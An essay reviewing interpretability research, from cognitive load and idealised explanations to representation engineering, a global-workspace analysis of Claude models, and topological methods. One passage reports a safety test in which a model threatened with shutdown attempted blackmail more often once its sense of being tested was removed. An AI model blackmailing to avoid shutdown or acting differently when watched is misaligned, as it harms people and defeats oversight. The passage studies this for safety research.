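For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. They argue that professionals need to know why a recommendation makes sense in terms of their own work. In their example, a system recommends a change in medication and explains it with scores such as +0.12 for age and +0.15 for kidney function. A nurse can read these numbers easily and still not know why the change is right for the patient.

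A shorter list of scores would not solve this problem. A medical reason may help the nurse more, but it explains why the recommendation is sensible, not how the system arrived at it. The reason could be correct even if the system had used an accidental pattern in its data. Meske and colleagues recognise that how to keep such explanations faithful is an open question.

Neither study measured cognitive load or compared longer explanations with shorter ones, so they don't test the earlier findings about length. They do support the view that an explanation has to fit its reader's knowledge and purpose. If it doesn't, reducing the number of lines may not make it more useful.

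### When people prefer simple explanations

A developer could avoid these difficulties by asking people which explanation they like best. In the experiments with aliens, people's ratings of how easy the rules were to use mostly matched how quickly they answered, but Lage and colleagues point out that answering faster also raised their rate of pay. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-fact formula than in the hidden eight-fact one, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely.

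People often prefer simple explanations. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* describes an experiment about a woman who has gained weight and feels tired and sick. Participants preferred the explanation that she is pregnant over the explanation that she has stopped exercising and has two illnesses. This preference can be reasonable, because three independent causes are usually less likely than one.

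People can prefer a simple explanation more strongly than the odds justify. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes an experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people diagnosed an alien that had two symptoms. They tended to choose one disease that caused both symptoms over two diseases that caused one each, even when the pair was more likely, and switched only when it was several times more likely.

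According to Jones, in *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, the psychologist Ori Friedman and colleagues concluded from seven experiments that people's taste for simple explanations may come from a broader preference for achieving goals efficiently. If so, the satisfaction a simple explanation gives is only weak evidence that it is true.

People often prefer more complex explanations when a question is about the real world. When researchers asked why China's population had kept growing under the one-child policy, participants preferred answers with several causes to answers with fewer. Lim and Oppenheimer suggest that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. They tested this in four studies with 1,263 people in total.

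In the first study, people read about four events, such as a university having a great year or a baseball team going through several bad seasons. Each description gave either one detail or three. People expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex when they read three details. Across the four events, they rated the expected complexity 5.6 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.0 for one detail, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. In another study, mixing good and bad news had a similar effect, although the number of facts stayed the same.

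When people wrote their own explanations, they used about 31 words for the more complex events and 26 for the simpler ones, but they named almost the same number of causes. They used most of the extra words to describe those causes in more depth. In the remaining study, people rated explanations that others had written. Each additional point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for complex events and 0.24 for simple ones.

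*Opponent uses of simplicity and complexity in causal explanation*, by Johnson, Valenti and Keil, offers a way to reconcile these findings: people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts well. Both are reasonable rules of thumb, but the explanation still needs to be tested. A long account of a neural network may seem convincing because of its detail, even if changing the network's activations would show that it is wrong.

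Producing explanations can also make learning worse. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder ran two experiments in which participants learned to categorise objects in one and people in the other. Asking participants to explain the categories made them look for broad patterns. This often helps people learn, but it made learning worse when the patterns had exceptions, because participants overgeneralised.

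Researchers label a network's features in a similar way, by looking at examples and trying to state what they have in common. The label "the sum ends in 5", for example, was too broad for Ameisen and colleagues' addition feature. The experiments on categories do not show that explaining caused this mistake, but they give some reason to ask people to look for exceptions before settling on a label.

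### From short rule lists to large networks

Most of these studies used explanations that would fit on a page. The alien rules had at most ten lines or five concepts, and the largest apartment formula used eight facts. The music recommender was more complex, but its explanations showed only four trees at a time. By comparison, Ameisen and colleagues' graph for a single acronym had 55 nodes at a completeness score of 0.70.

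If every node took six seconds, as a new concept did in the alien experiment, a reader would need about five and a half minutes for all 55, which is manageable for a researcher. But nobody has shown that the time stays at six seconds per concept beyond five concepts. There is reason to expect it to rise, because the reader also has to understand how the nodes affect each other, and 55 nodes have 1,485 possible pairs. Even if only a small share are connected, the reader has far more to consider together than in a list of rules.

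An explanation of a network is also difficult to use because it is inexact. The alien rules and the apartment formula were exact, so anyone who followed them correctly got the right answer. Someone reading an attribution graph has to remember that some influence comes from error nodes and that some labels may be wrong. Kulesza and colleagues' participants faced a milder version of this problem, and those with the least accurate explanations came to distrust those explanations.

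However, most participants in these studies were members of the public who had a few minutes for each question and no reason to study the system further. A researcher may spend weeks on one circuit and can write notes, run tests and learn the vocabulary, so the exact times and effect sizes do not transfer to research. But researchers also have limited working memory, and they too can concentrate on an explanation and miss what is unusual about the case.

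A direct test could use the circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models, because these circuits come from real language models but are small enough to show in full. Researchers could show people versions of the same circuit with different numbers of nodes but the same layout, measure their cognitive load, and ask them to predict when the model would fail, as Gao's team did when they predicted that long lists would confuse the bracket circuit. If predictions stopped improving beyond a certain number of nodes, that number would show how much detail those readers could use. If a better layout or training in the vocabulary then raised the limit, some of the difficulty would have come from the presentation or the readers' lack of preparation.

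## When is a simplified explanation good enough?

If readers can use only a limited amount of detail, most explanations of large networks will have to leave something out. Some philosophers argue that science depends on such omissions, and that a good explanation can include claims its author knows to be false.

### What an imaginary gas explains

The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). Physicists derive it by assuming that gas molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. No real gas fits these assumptions, but the law's predictions are close at low pressures and high temperatures.

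In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) calls inaccuracies felicitous when they help people see patterns they would otherwise miss. For example, when a drop of water is about to break away from a tap, a physicist can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. This simplification shows why many different liquids have the same shape at the moment a drop breaks off. Elgin argues that someone who solved the full equations, including gravity and the shape of the tap, would not learn from the solution that gravity is irrelevant at that moment. On this view, even a reader with unlimited memory would need the simplification.

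Some philosophers reply that we learn nothing from the falsehood itself. They think the understanding comes from the true claim that gravity makes almost no difference just before the drop breaks off, and they see the false picture as only a convenient way to convey that claim. On either view, the simplification works only if the omitted detail makes little difference to the pattern someone wants to understand.

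### Explaining why this happened rather than that

Everyday explanations leave out most causes too. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, summarises computer scientist Tim Miller's review of research on human explanation. Miller found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that they select a few causes from what may be an infinite number. In Sarkar's example, a mother asks her son why he ate his brother's dessert. "I was hungry" may be true, but she wants to know why he didn't leave his brother's share alone. "He stole a sausage from me first" answers that. Similarly, someone who asks why a bank declined her loan usually wants to know what would have led the bank to approve it.

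*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) uses the argument from science to defend methods such as LIME, which explains a single decision without looking inside the network. To explain a declined loan application, LIME makes many altered copies of the application and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum of features, such as income and debt, to imitate the network's decisions, giving priority to the copies most like the original. The features with the largest weights are the explanation. LIME simplifies the network but does not decompose it. In one well-known case, it showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

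Critics quoted by Fleisher say that methods such as LIME produce only "ersatz understanding". They object that LIME's formula works differently from the network and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that they prevent understanding. The ideal gas law has the same faults, and students still learn something about gases from it. He argues that LIME also has the law's advantages. Its formula is simple enough to follow, it marks some features as unimportant by setting them to zero, and it picks out the pattern that matters to the applicant, such as the effect of a small rise in income.

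The full argument for simplification is then:

1. An explanation can give real understanding even if parts of it are false.
2. It can do this when the false parts concern details that make no difference to the reader's question.
3. Someone who asks why a network did one thing rather than another needs only the causes that made the difference.
4. So an explanation that gets those causes right is good enough for that person, whatever else it leaves out.

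### Knowing when the simplification fails

The ideal gas law is false, but physicists know when it is too false to use. They can add corrections for the interactions between molecules:

PV / nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. Suppose B is −0.1 litres per mole (a mole is a fixed number of molecules). If each mole fills 20 litres, the first correction is only −0.5%. If someone compresses the gas until each mole fills 0.2 litres, the first correction is −50%, so a physicist can tell without an experiment that the simple law no longer works.

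Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that the people who use the gas law also generally know enough physics to recognise its limits, while many people who receive explanations of AI systems know little about machine learning. Sullivan argues that before anyone treats a method like LIME as a successful idealisation, it should pass a test showing that it distorts only what makes no difference. One possible test requires the explanation e to give the same answer as the network b for every input:

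e(x) = b(x) for every x

In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method came close to 85% agreement and LIME often scored lower. Even perfect agreement would establish only behavioural faithfulness. Another test starts with X, all the features of one input, and removes any set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The decision should stay the same:

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every such Y

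With ten supposedly irrelevant features, there are 1,023 sets to remove. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test.

In his earlier paper, Fleisher considers the more general question of how anyone can be sure that such an explanation is true of a network nobody fully understands. He argues that scientists face a similar problem with bat evolution and subatomic particles, which they can understand only through imperfect models. They trust a model if it predicts well and has other virtues, and he thinks explanations of AI should meet the same standard. He concedes that many may not meet it yet, since different methods often identify different features as most important to the same decision.

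People who explain networks have one advantage over physicists, because they can run the network on any input and compare the result with the explanation. LIME can also show when no simple formula fits the network near a given input. But these checks cover only the inputs someone tries. Physicists can use a gas's density to predict when the ideal gas law will fail, but there is no general measure for predicting which new inputs will make an explanation of a network fail.

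### Details that matter only sometimes

A detail that doesn't matter for one decision can determine another. LIME gives most weight to small changes, so it may rate a feature as unimportant even if a large change in that feature would reverse the decision. Fleisher considers this an advantage for applicants, who are more likely to be able to make small changes. But it is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to know how the network treats people very different from the applicant.

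It is also unclear who should decide which causes a reader needs. Sarkar argues that no explanation is neutral, because people explain things with some outcome in mind and even a mathematical definition of a good explanation reflects a choice. A bank that can produce several explanations of the same decision can show the applicant the most agreeable one. Sullivan calls this explanation hacking, and also cites researchers who got LIME to hide the feature that mattered most. A partial account can therefore make people overconfident in a system even if everything in the account is true. In the apartment-price experiments, a related problem arose without any intent to deceive, as people who could see the formula corrected its worst mistake less than those who couldn't.

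### One loan network explained to two people

To see how much depends on the reader, suppose a bank uses a network whose behaviour happens to follow a short rule. (Real networks are rarely this tidy.) With amounts in thousands of pounds, the rule is:

score = income − 2 × debt − penalty

The network approves applicants who score 20 or more. It subtracts a penalty of 50 points from the score of anyone whose credit file is less than a year old, which is one applicant in 200. The simplified explanation leaves out this penalty.

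Maria earns 40, owes 15 and has had a credit file for ten years. Her score is 10, so the network declines her application. The bank explains that her debt was too high for her income and that the network would have approved her if she had owed 10. This explanation is true, and the penalty it omits was zero in her case, so mentioning the penalty would give her more to think about without helping her understand the decision.

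An auditor wants to know whether the network turns away people who should get loans. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 applicants have new files, and that 300 of these would qualify without the penalty. The simplified explanation predicts the wrong decision only for those 300, so it is 99.7% accurate but wrong about exactly the people the auditor is looking for. If the auditor checks 100 applications at random, there is about a 61% chance that none of them has a new file, in which case all the explanations would seem sensible and the auditor would see no sign of the penalty.

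The omission can also matter to an applicant. Tom earns 70, owes 5 and has had a credit file for six months, so his score is 10. The bank could truthfully tell him that paying off his debt would raise his score to 20, but the debt lowered his score by only 10 points, while his new file lowered it by 50. Sullivan warns that advice on how to reverse a decision can hide the main reason for it, especially when that reason is something a person cannot change, such as race or gender. She accepts the omission if the bank makes clear that it is giving advice and not explaining the decision. But Tom needs to know about the penalty if he wants to challenge it.

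Good advice also depends on facts outside the network. If Maria pays off her debt by selling the van she uses for work, her income may fall and the network may decline her again. Advice about what to do has to account for the connection between her van and her income, even if an explanation of the decision can leave it out because the network doesn't use it.

Simplified explanations can still help the auditor. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato observes that a network used to suggest possible new drugs need not be reliable if someone tests each suggestion independently. Its reliability matters much more when nobody can run such tests, or when people need to know how many cases it missed. The same is true of explanations. If an explanation suggests that the age of a credit file matters, the auditor can change the age and run the network again, so a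 false lead only wastes time. But if the explanations suggest nothing suspicious, the auditor has nothing to check. A simplified explanation is therefore better evidence that a particular fault exists than that there are no faults.

### Models that are useful without good explanations

Sarkar thinks explanations may never catch up with the complexity of the largest models, because models keep growing while people can absorb only so much information. A one-page explanation of a language model with seven billion weights has to cover about 640 times as many weights as a one-page explanation of ResNet-18, which has eleven million. The number of weights is only a rough guide to what an explanation must cover, but Sarkar expects explanations of larger models to lose more detail.

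Sarkar finds this less worrying than it sounds, because models can be useful before anyone can explain them, and even when both the model and its explanation are wrong. For centuries, astronomers accurately predicted the movements of the planets using epicycles, small circles added to the planets' supposed orbits around the Earth. A simple spelling program can save time even if it mishandles technical terms, because the writer can correct those by hand. Studies that Sarkar cites found that people rarely wanted explanations from media recommendation and search-completion systems in everyday use, and that reading them could take more effort than it was worth.

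These examples support using unexplained models for tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to notice. Astronomers could see when a planet was not where they had predicted, and the writer can see a misspelled word, but the bank does not find out whether the people it turned away would have repaid their loans. Sarkar agrees that explanation is key when errors have serious consequences, and notes that the same general-purpose model may have both low-risk and high-risk uses. A company therefore has to consider each use when deciding how much explanation its model needs.

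### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Philosophers had already proposed judging explanations by their use. Páez argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that researchers need an account of what it means for someone to understand a model or a decision, because without one, their attempts to explain either have no well-defined goal.

In 2025 and 2026, some mechanistic researchers, including a team at Google DeepMind, adopted a related approach called pragmatic interpretability. They ask whether a partial understanding of a network's mechanism is enough to improve performance on a task with a measurable result, and whether a simpler method would do as well. For example, Smith and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe at detecting harmful requests.

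With this approach, researchers can test whether an explanation is good enough. For the loan network, they could ask auditors to find the penalty for new files, giving some of them the simplified explanation and letting the others only run the network. The explanation would be useful if it helped the auditors who had it, even though it is incomplete, but its 99.7% accuracy would not matter if it didn't help them.

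However, the result depends on the task researchers choose. In the DeepMind study, a test using only familiar requests would have missed most of the harm caused by the autoencoder's loss of information. Researchers can also build tests more easily for faults they already know about. Auditors who find a planted penalty might still miss a fault nobody has thought of.

A method can also succeed at a task without explaining anything. A probe that detects harmful requests may be all a company needs to block them. But engineers who want to change how the network responds to such requests may need to understand the mechanism behind its responses, and a high detection score is not evidence that they understand it.

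## Can patterns across a whole network explain what its parts do not?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think interpretability research should begin with patterns across many activations, like those that probes detect. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, they argue that researchers should spend less on tracing circuits and more on studying the behaviour of the network as a whole.

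### The case for starting at the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott begin with complex systems, such as the weather, living things and minds. These have huge numbers of parts joined by many weak connections, and the whole has properties that no part has. Scientists usually study such systems at the level where regularities appear. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott then claim that neural networks are complex systems too, and that their complexity makes them capable. They conclude that interpretability should start with high-level patterns, as these other sciences do.

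They also doubt that anyone could explain a network by working up from its parts. A driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces often can't say why, and a network of comparable complexity may not contain steps a person could follow. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a readable account has to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often arise. They judge that a decade of work on single units, circuits and sparse autoencoders has produced almost nothing of use.

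The weakest step in the argument is the comparison between the weather and networks. Forecasters can average over molecules of air because the molecules are interchangeable, but a network's units are not. The success of gas laws therefore gives no reason to expect equally simple laws for networks.

Biology is a better comparison, and it has gained from studying both high-level patterns and the parts beneath them. In the 1860s, Gregor Mendel found regular ratios in how pea plants inherit their traits, without knowing anything about the molecules involved. His rules could not explain why some traits tend to be inherited together. Biologists later found that the genes for such traits lie close together on the same chromosome. Sickle-cell disease results from a change to a single letter of one gene, which nobody could have discovered from Mendel's ratios. In both cases, studying the parts explained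 something that the high-level pattern left out. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about exceptions, so they have a reason to want research on the parts to continue.

Proponents of the whole-network approach see it as a strong argument for their view that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers. They infer that the organisation between components matters much more than the components in isolation. But models would also keep their behaviour if several layers did similar work. Studying what each layer does could still be informative, just as doctors learn a lot by finding out what a kidney does, even though a person can live with one.

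Their point about terabytes and paragraphs is stronger, and Suzuki and Wang's theorem supports part of it. But the theorem applies to every kind of explanation, including top-down ones. Experiments can test the essay's positive claim that some high-level patterns are simple enough to understand and still useful for predicting and changing what a network does.

### Finding a direction and testing it

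The essay recommends representation engineering, a method that Hendrycks helped develop. It takes patterns of activity across many units as its basic objects, instead of units or circuits. A researcher who wants to study honesty might go through these steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. One prompt in each pair asks the model to answer a question honestly, and the other asks it to lie.
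2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average activations for the dishonest prompts from the average for the honest ones. The result is a direction in the model's activation space.
4. Read a new statement by measuring how far its activations lie along this direction.
5. Add or subtract the direction while the model is running, and check whether its behaviour changes.

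Suppose a layer has only two activations, and they average (5, 3) on honest prompts and (1, 3) on dishonest ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction runs along the first number. A new statement with activations of (4, 7) scores 4, which is closer to the honest average of 5 than to the dishonest average of 1. For the last step, the researcher uses

new activations = old activations + α × direction

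where α sets the strength. With α at −1, (4, 7) becomes (0, 7). If the model then starts to lie, the direction affects its honesty.

The last step is necessary because the others can succeed for the wrong reason. If the honest prompts were all longer than the dishonest ones, the direction would partly measure length but could still separate the two groups perfectly. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that researchers have used such interventions to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and to remove dangerous knowledge.

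### Which part of a direction does the work?

A direction can pass the last step even if most of it has no effect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found evidence of this, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To get a concept's direction, they prompted the model to talk about the concept, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each direction into two parts with a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that a model is ready to output.

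A Jacobian is a table in which each entry gives how much one activation in the final layer changes when one activation in an earlier layer rises slightly. The team averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, counting effects on the current token and all later ones. They then combined the average table with the weights that turn final activations into token scores, which gave one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the earlier layer's activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point.

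The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.6 in one prompt and lowers it by 0.5 and 0.1 in two others. The average effect is zero, so the lens doesn't connect that push with "spider". It does connect "spider" with a push that raises the score by 0.2 in all three prompts.

At a typical position in the middle layers, only about 25 of these directions are active above chance. The team calls the set of all combinations of a few such directions the J-space. They split each concept's direction into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Then they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Just before it answered, they exchanged its choice for another item, using only one part of the direction at a time and scaling the changes to the same size:

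| What the team exchanged | Share of the concept direction's variance | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|
| The J-space part | 6–7% | 59% of trials |
| Everything else | About 93% | 5% of trials |

The swap worked in 88% of trials when the team used the lens's own directions for the two words. When the team swapped the part outside the J-space but held the relevant J-space values fixed, the effect fell to zero. So the little influence this part had on the answer went through the J-space.

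A second experiment used 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. Swapping the J-space part of that step's direction produced the new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the direction produced it 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when the team held the J-space values fixed.

These results suggest that a network can use part of a direction and not the rest. Most of a direction found by subtracting averages may correlate with the concept without affecting what the model says about it. The other 93% could still affect behaviour that these experiments did not measure.

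### Reading a step that the model does not write

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". At intermediate layers, the lens shows "spider", although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 similar questions, the swap made the new answer the most likely one 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

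The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8". Exchanging it would then have changed the answer directly, without showing anything about an intermediate step. To check this, the team compared exchanging the intermediate concept with exchanging the answer at different depths. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to work out the animal before the number of legs.

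The same exchange can change the answers to several questions. After the team exchanged "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 exchanges produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101. Exchanges mostly failed when the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, and they failed especially often with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the lens's.

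Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. When the team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said that the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

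In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking how many characters each line contains, but the lens showed no numbers. When the team asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and exchanging them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where it broke the lines. A reader who looked only at the J-space would have learned how the model answers questions about line length but missed how it uses line length when it writes.

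### How far does the comparison with a workspace go?

This division of labour resembles one in global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. In this theory, many specialised brain processes run in parallel without awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role, but take no position on whether models have any subjective experience.

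Models' ability to report what is in the J-space is poor evidence for this comparison, because the team designed the lens to find what models can report. The other similarities are better evidence, because the design did not guarantee them. When the team removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a wide range of layers, the model still classified the mood of texts and answered multiple-choice questions well, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its performance on mathematics problems suffered less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

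The network's weights also act differently on these directions than on others. In the middle layers, blocks of ordinary units amplify them roughly ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads specialise in copying them from one token to another. The team found this by disabling the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that seemed best suited to copying them. The rate at which the model correctly reported a concept the team had planted in its activations then fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads caused no similar drop.

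Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, commented on the paper at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They pointed out that an early draft lacked evidence of ignition. In people, a faint image tends to enter awareness either fully or not at all, and they proposed looking for a similar jump in the model.

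The published paper includes such a test. The team gave the model inputs that blended two country names in different proportions, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In early layers, the activations followed the blend gradually. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they mostly settled on one country or the other. However, this jump appeared in the activations as a whole and was only somewhat sharper in the J-space.

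Transformers also differ clearly from brains. Loops between brain areas can sustain a thought, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Its attention heads can retrieve what it computed for much earlier tokens, so it has less need to keep information active. Dehaene and Naccache also note that people can hold only three or four items in working memory, far fewer than 25. They suspect that many of the 25 directions express the same idea. A later experiment supports this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at a time.

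In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers the discovery important for understanding models and making them safer "whether or not it is analogous to a global workspace". He also warns that it is easy to read too much into interpretations made after seeing the results. This seems right. The swaps of "spider" and "ant" would be just as informative if nobody had proposed the workspace theory, although the theory suggested useful experiments, such as the one with blended countries.

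### A direction is a drastic simplification

An honesty score leaves out a great deal, even though it doesn't break the network into parts. In the two-number example, it ignores the second number. If that number represents whether a statement is a joke, someone who reads only the score can't tell a joke from a lie. The score therefore simplifies at least as much as most circuit diagrams do. Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint that a short account loses unusual cases also applies to the method they prefer.

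Even with a direction for every token in the vocabulary, the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Most of what it leaves out may be routine, such as grammar or the length of a line. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as the choice of where to break a line does.

The lens also loses information about the concepts it does find. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" could give the same list of words, because the lens shows which concepts are active but not how they relate. A concept with no single-token name, such as "prompt injection", appears as separate words that the reader has to put together. At some positions, the team could not make sense of the words at all.

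Adding directions makes the method more like the one Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise. The lens splits activations into named pieces, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and the team traced some of those pieces through particular attention heads. This gives a fuller explanation than a single score, but it relies more on breaking the network into parts.

Changing a direction to alter one behaviour can also alter others. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Gurnee's team removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, but blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180.

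It is less clear why the attempts increased. The model may have behaved well partly because it internally detected the test. But removing the directions also made the model less likely to write that the situation was fictional, and what a model writes affects what it does next. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

In another experiment, the team removed the strongest lens directions while the model was describing its own experience, and its language became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when it described how another person felt on opening a letter. Without the second test, a researcher could easily have concluded, too narrowly, that the directions represent something about the model itself.

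### What shapes can show

Activations can be arranged in ways that no single straight direction captures, such as the circle of months that earlier work found in language models. Researchers can use persistent homology, a method from the mathematical field of topology, to find a circle without knowing in advance that it is there.

Suppose a model's activations for the twelve months lie evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 1, and a small ball around each point grows at the same rate as the others. When the balls' radius reaches about 0.26, neighbouring balls touch and form a ring with a hole in the middle. The hole closes only when their radius reaches 1. A hole that lasts this long is good evidence of a real loop, because holes in a random cloud of points tend to close soon after they open.

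*Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) reviews several studies that use such methods. One examined a ResNet-18 trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. In the final layers, the activations formed a branching shape with separate branches for different classes. In early layers, background pixels already partly separated the classes. This is useful to know because a classifier that relies on backgrounds may fail when an object appears somewhere unusual.

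The researchers trained the network 100 times and found that the differences in shape between layers did not depend on the random starting weights. Someone who compared the trained networks weight by weight would find them all different and could easily miss this shared pattern. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that some regularities are visible only at a higher level. As the researchers added noise to the images, the shape became less distinct and accuracy fell. But noise could have caused both changes, so this does not show that the shape affects accuracy.

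Gabrielsson and Carlsson tested this more directly in another study that Rabiza reviews, using shapes formed by weights instead of activations. The first layer of an image network contains filters, small grids of weights that each respond to a simple pattern. In many networks, these filters form a loop in which each filter detects an edge, and the angle of the edge turns gradually from one filter to the next.

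Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained three kinds of network on handwritten digits, identical except for the first layer. They fixed that layer to an ideal loop of filters in the first kind, fixed it to random filters in the second, and let it learn freely in the third. They then tested the networks on photographs of house numbers. The networks with the ideal loop were substantially more accurate than the other two kinds.

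So giving a network the loop can help it recognise unfamiliar images. Rabiza points out that nobody tested whether removing a learned loop would make a network perform worse. The loop differs from random filters both in its shape and in having only good edge detectors. To separate the effects of these two differences, researchers could compare the loop with equally good edge detectors that cover only a few angles and so don't form a loop.

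### Can a shape explain without being a cause?

Rabiza argues that some topological properties explain a network's behaviour without causing it. A topological property is one that survives stretching and bending, such as the number of holes in an object. In a network, it can also be a pattern of connections. Rabiza uses a schema from the philosopher Daniel Kostić, in which a topological property explains a result if the network has the property, the result occurs, the result would have been different if the property had been different, and citing the property answers the question someone is asking about the result.

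The clearest case comes from the researcher Chris Olah. A network has to sort numbers into two classes:

class A: from −1/3 to 1/3  class B: from −1 to −2/3, and from 2/3 to 1

Suppose the network has one inner unit, whose output always rises as its input rises. The unit can stretch or squeeze the number line but can't reorder it, so class A stays between the two halves of class B. The network classifies with a single cut-off, and no cut-off puts A on one side and all of B on the other. Adding more layers with one unit each doesn't help, because A stays in the middle.

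With two units, the task becomes easy. One unit can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and the number belongs to A when only the first is on. For the same reason, if one class is a disc and the other is a ring around it, the network needs a layer with at least three units. With only two, it can bend and stretch the flat surface but can't lift the disc out of the ring. (If the two classes simply lay side by side, one unit would be enough.)

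A record of every weight in a failed one-unit network would show how it reached each wrong answer, but not that every other choice of weights would also have failed. The argument about order shows this in a few sentences. On Rabiza's view, it explains the failure by mathematical necessity. The shape of the data and the number of units do not precede and cause the failure, as a faulty weight might.

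A defender of mechanistic explanation can reply that adding a second unit and retraining the network would remove the failure, which looks like ordinary cause and effect. Rabiza concedes that in such a small network the topology and the causal structure coincide. The explanation's scope matters more than whether we call it causal. It omits almost everything about any particular network, but nothing relevant to why all one-unit networks fail. It also refers to the number of units without assigning a function to any of them, so it is non-reductive in the sense that it does not decompose the network.

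Few explanations of larger networks reach this standard. Rabiza's main objection is that the research often finds only correlations. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving the needle would not prevent it. One study predicted the accuracy of image networks from the shape formed by correlations among their activations, with errors between 4.6% and 8.45%. The method used no test images, which could save developers from having to collect them. But the researchers did not test whether changing the shape would change the accuracy. Such a test would be hard because any change to the shape would also change much else in the network. Rabiza therefore calls such results candidate explanations.

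Some of the best-tested cases that Rabiza gives for explaining individual predictions involve networks whose input is itself a web of connections. Suppose a network predicts from someone's friendships that he will take up basketball. A program can search for the smallest set of friendships whose removal changes the prediction. If removing his links to one close group of basketball players is enough, those links made the difference. This test provides evidence about why the network made the prediction, but the evidence concerns the pattern in the data and doesn't explain the network's own steps.

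## Can the way a network was trained explain what it became?

Circuits, directions and shapes all describe a finished network. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a capable network has a compact description and proposed explaining it by what produced it. A training recipe consists of an architecture (how the units connect), a loss function (how to measure the network's errors) and a learning rule (how those errors change the weights). Even for a strong Go program, these fit on a few pages of code. The rest of the network's content comes from the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording treat as impossible to compress.

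They point out that papers announcing new networks already follow this pattern: they give the recipe in equations, refer the reader to a dataset and don't try to explain the weights. Someone who understands the recipe can change it or use it for a new task, but someone with only the weights of an image classifier can do little except classify more images of the same kinds.

Explaining a network by how it was trained doesn't decompose it, because the explanation doesn't describe what individual units do. How much the explanation simplifies depends on how much of the training it includes. The code, the data and the random numbers used during training together determine the network exactly, but a reader would have to repeat the training to learn much from them. The code alone is readable, but it applies equally to every network trained with it.

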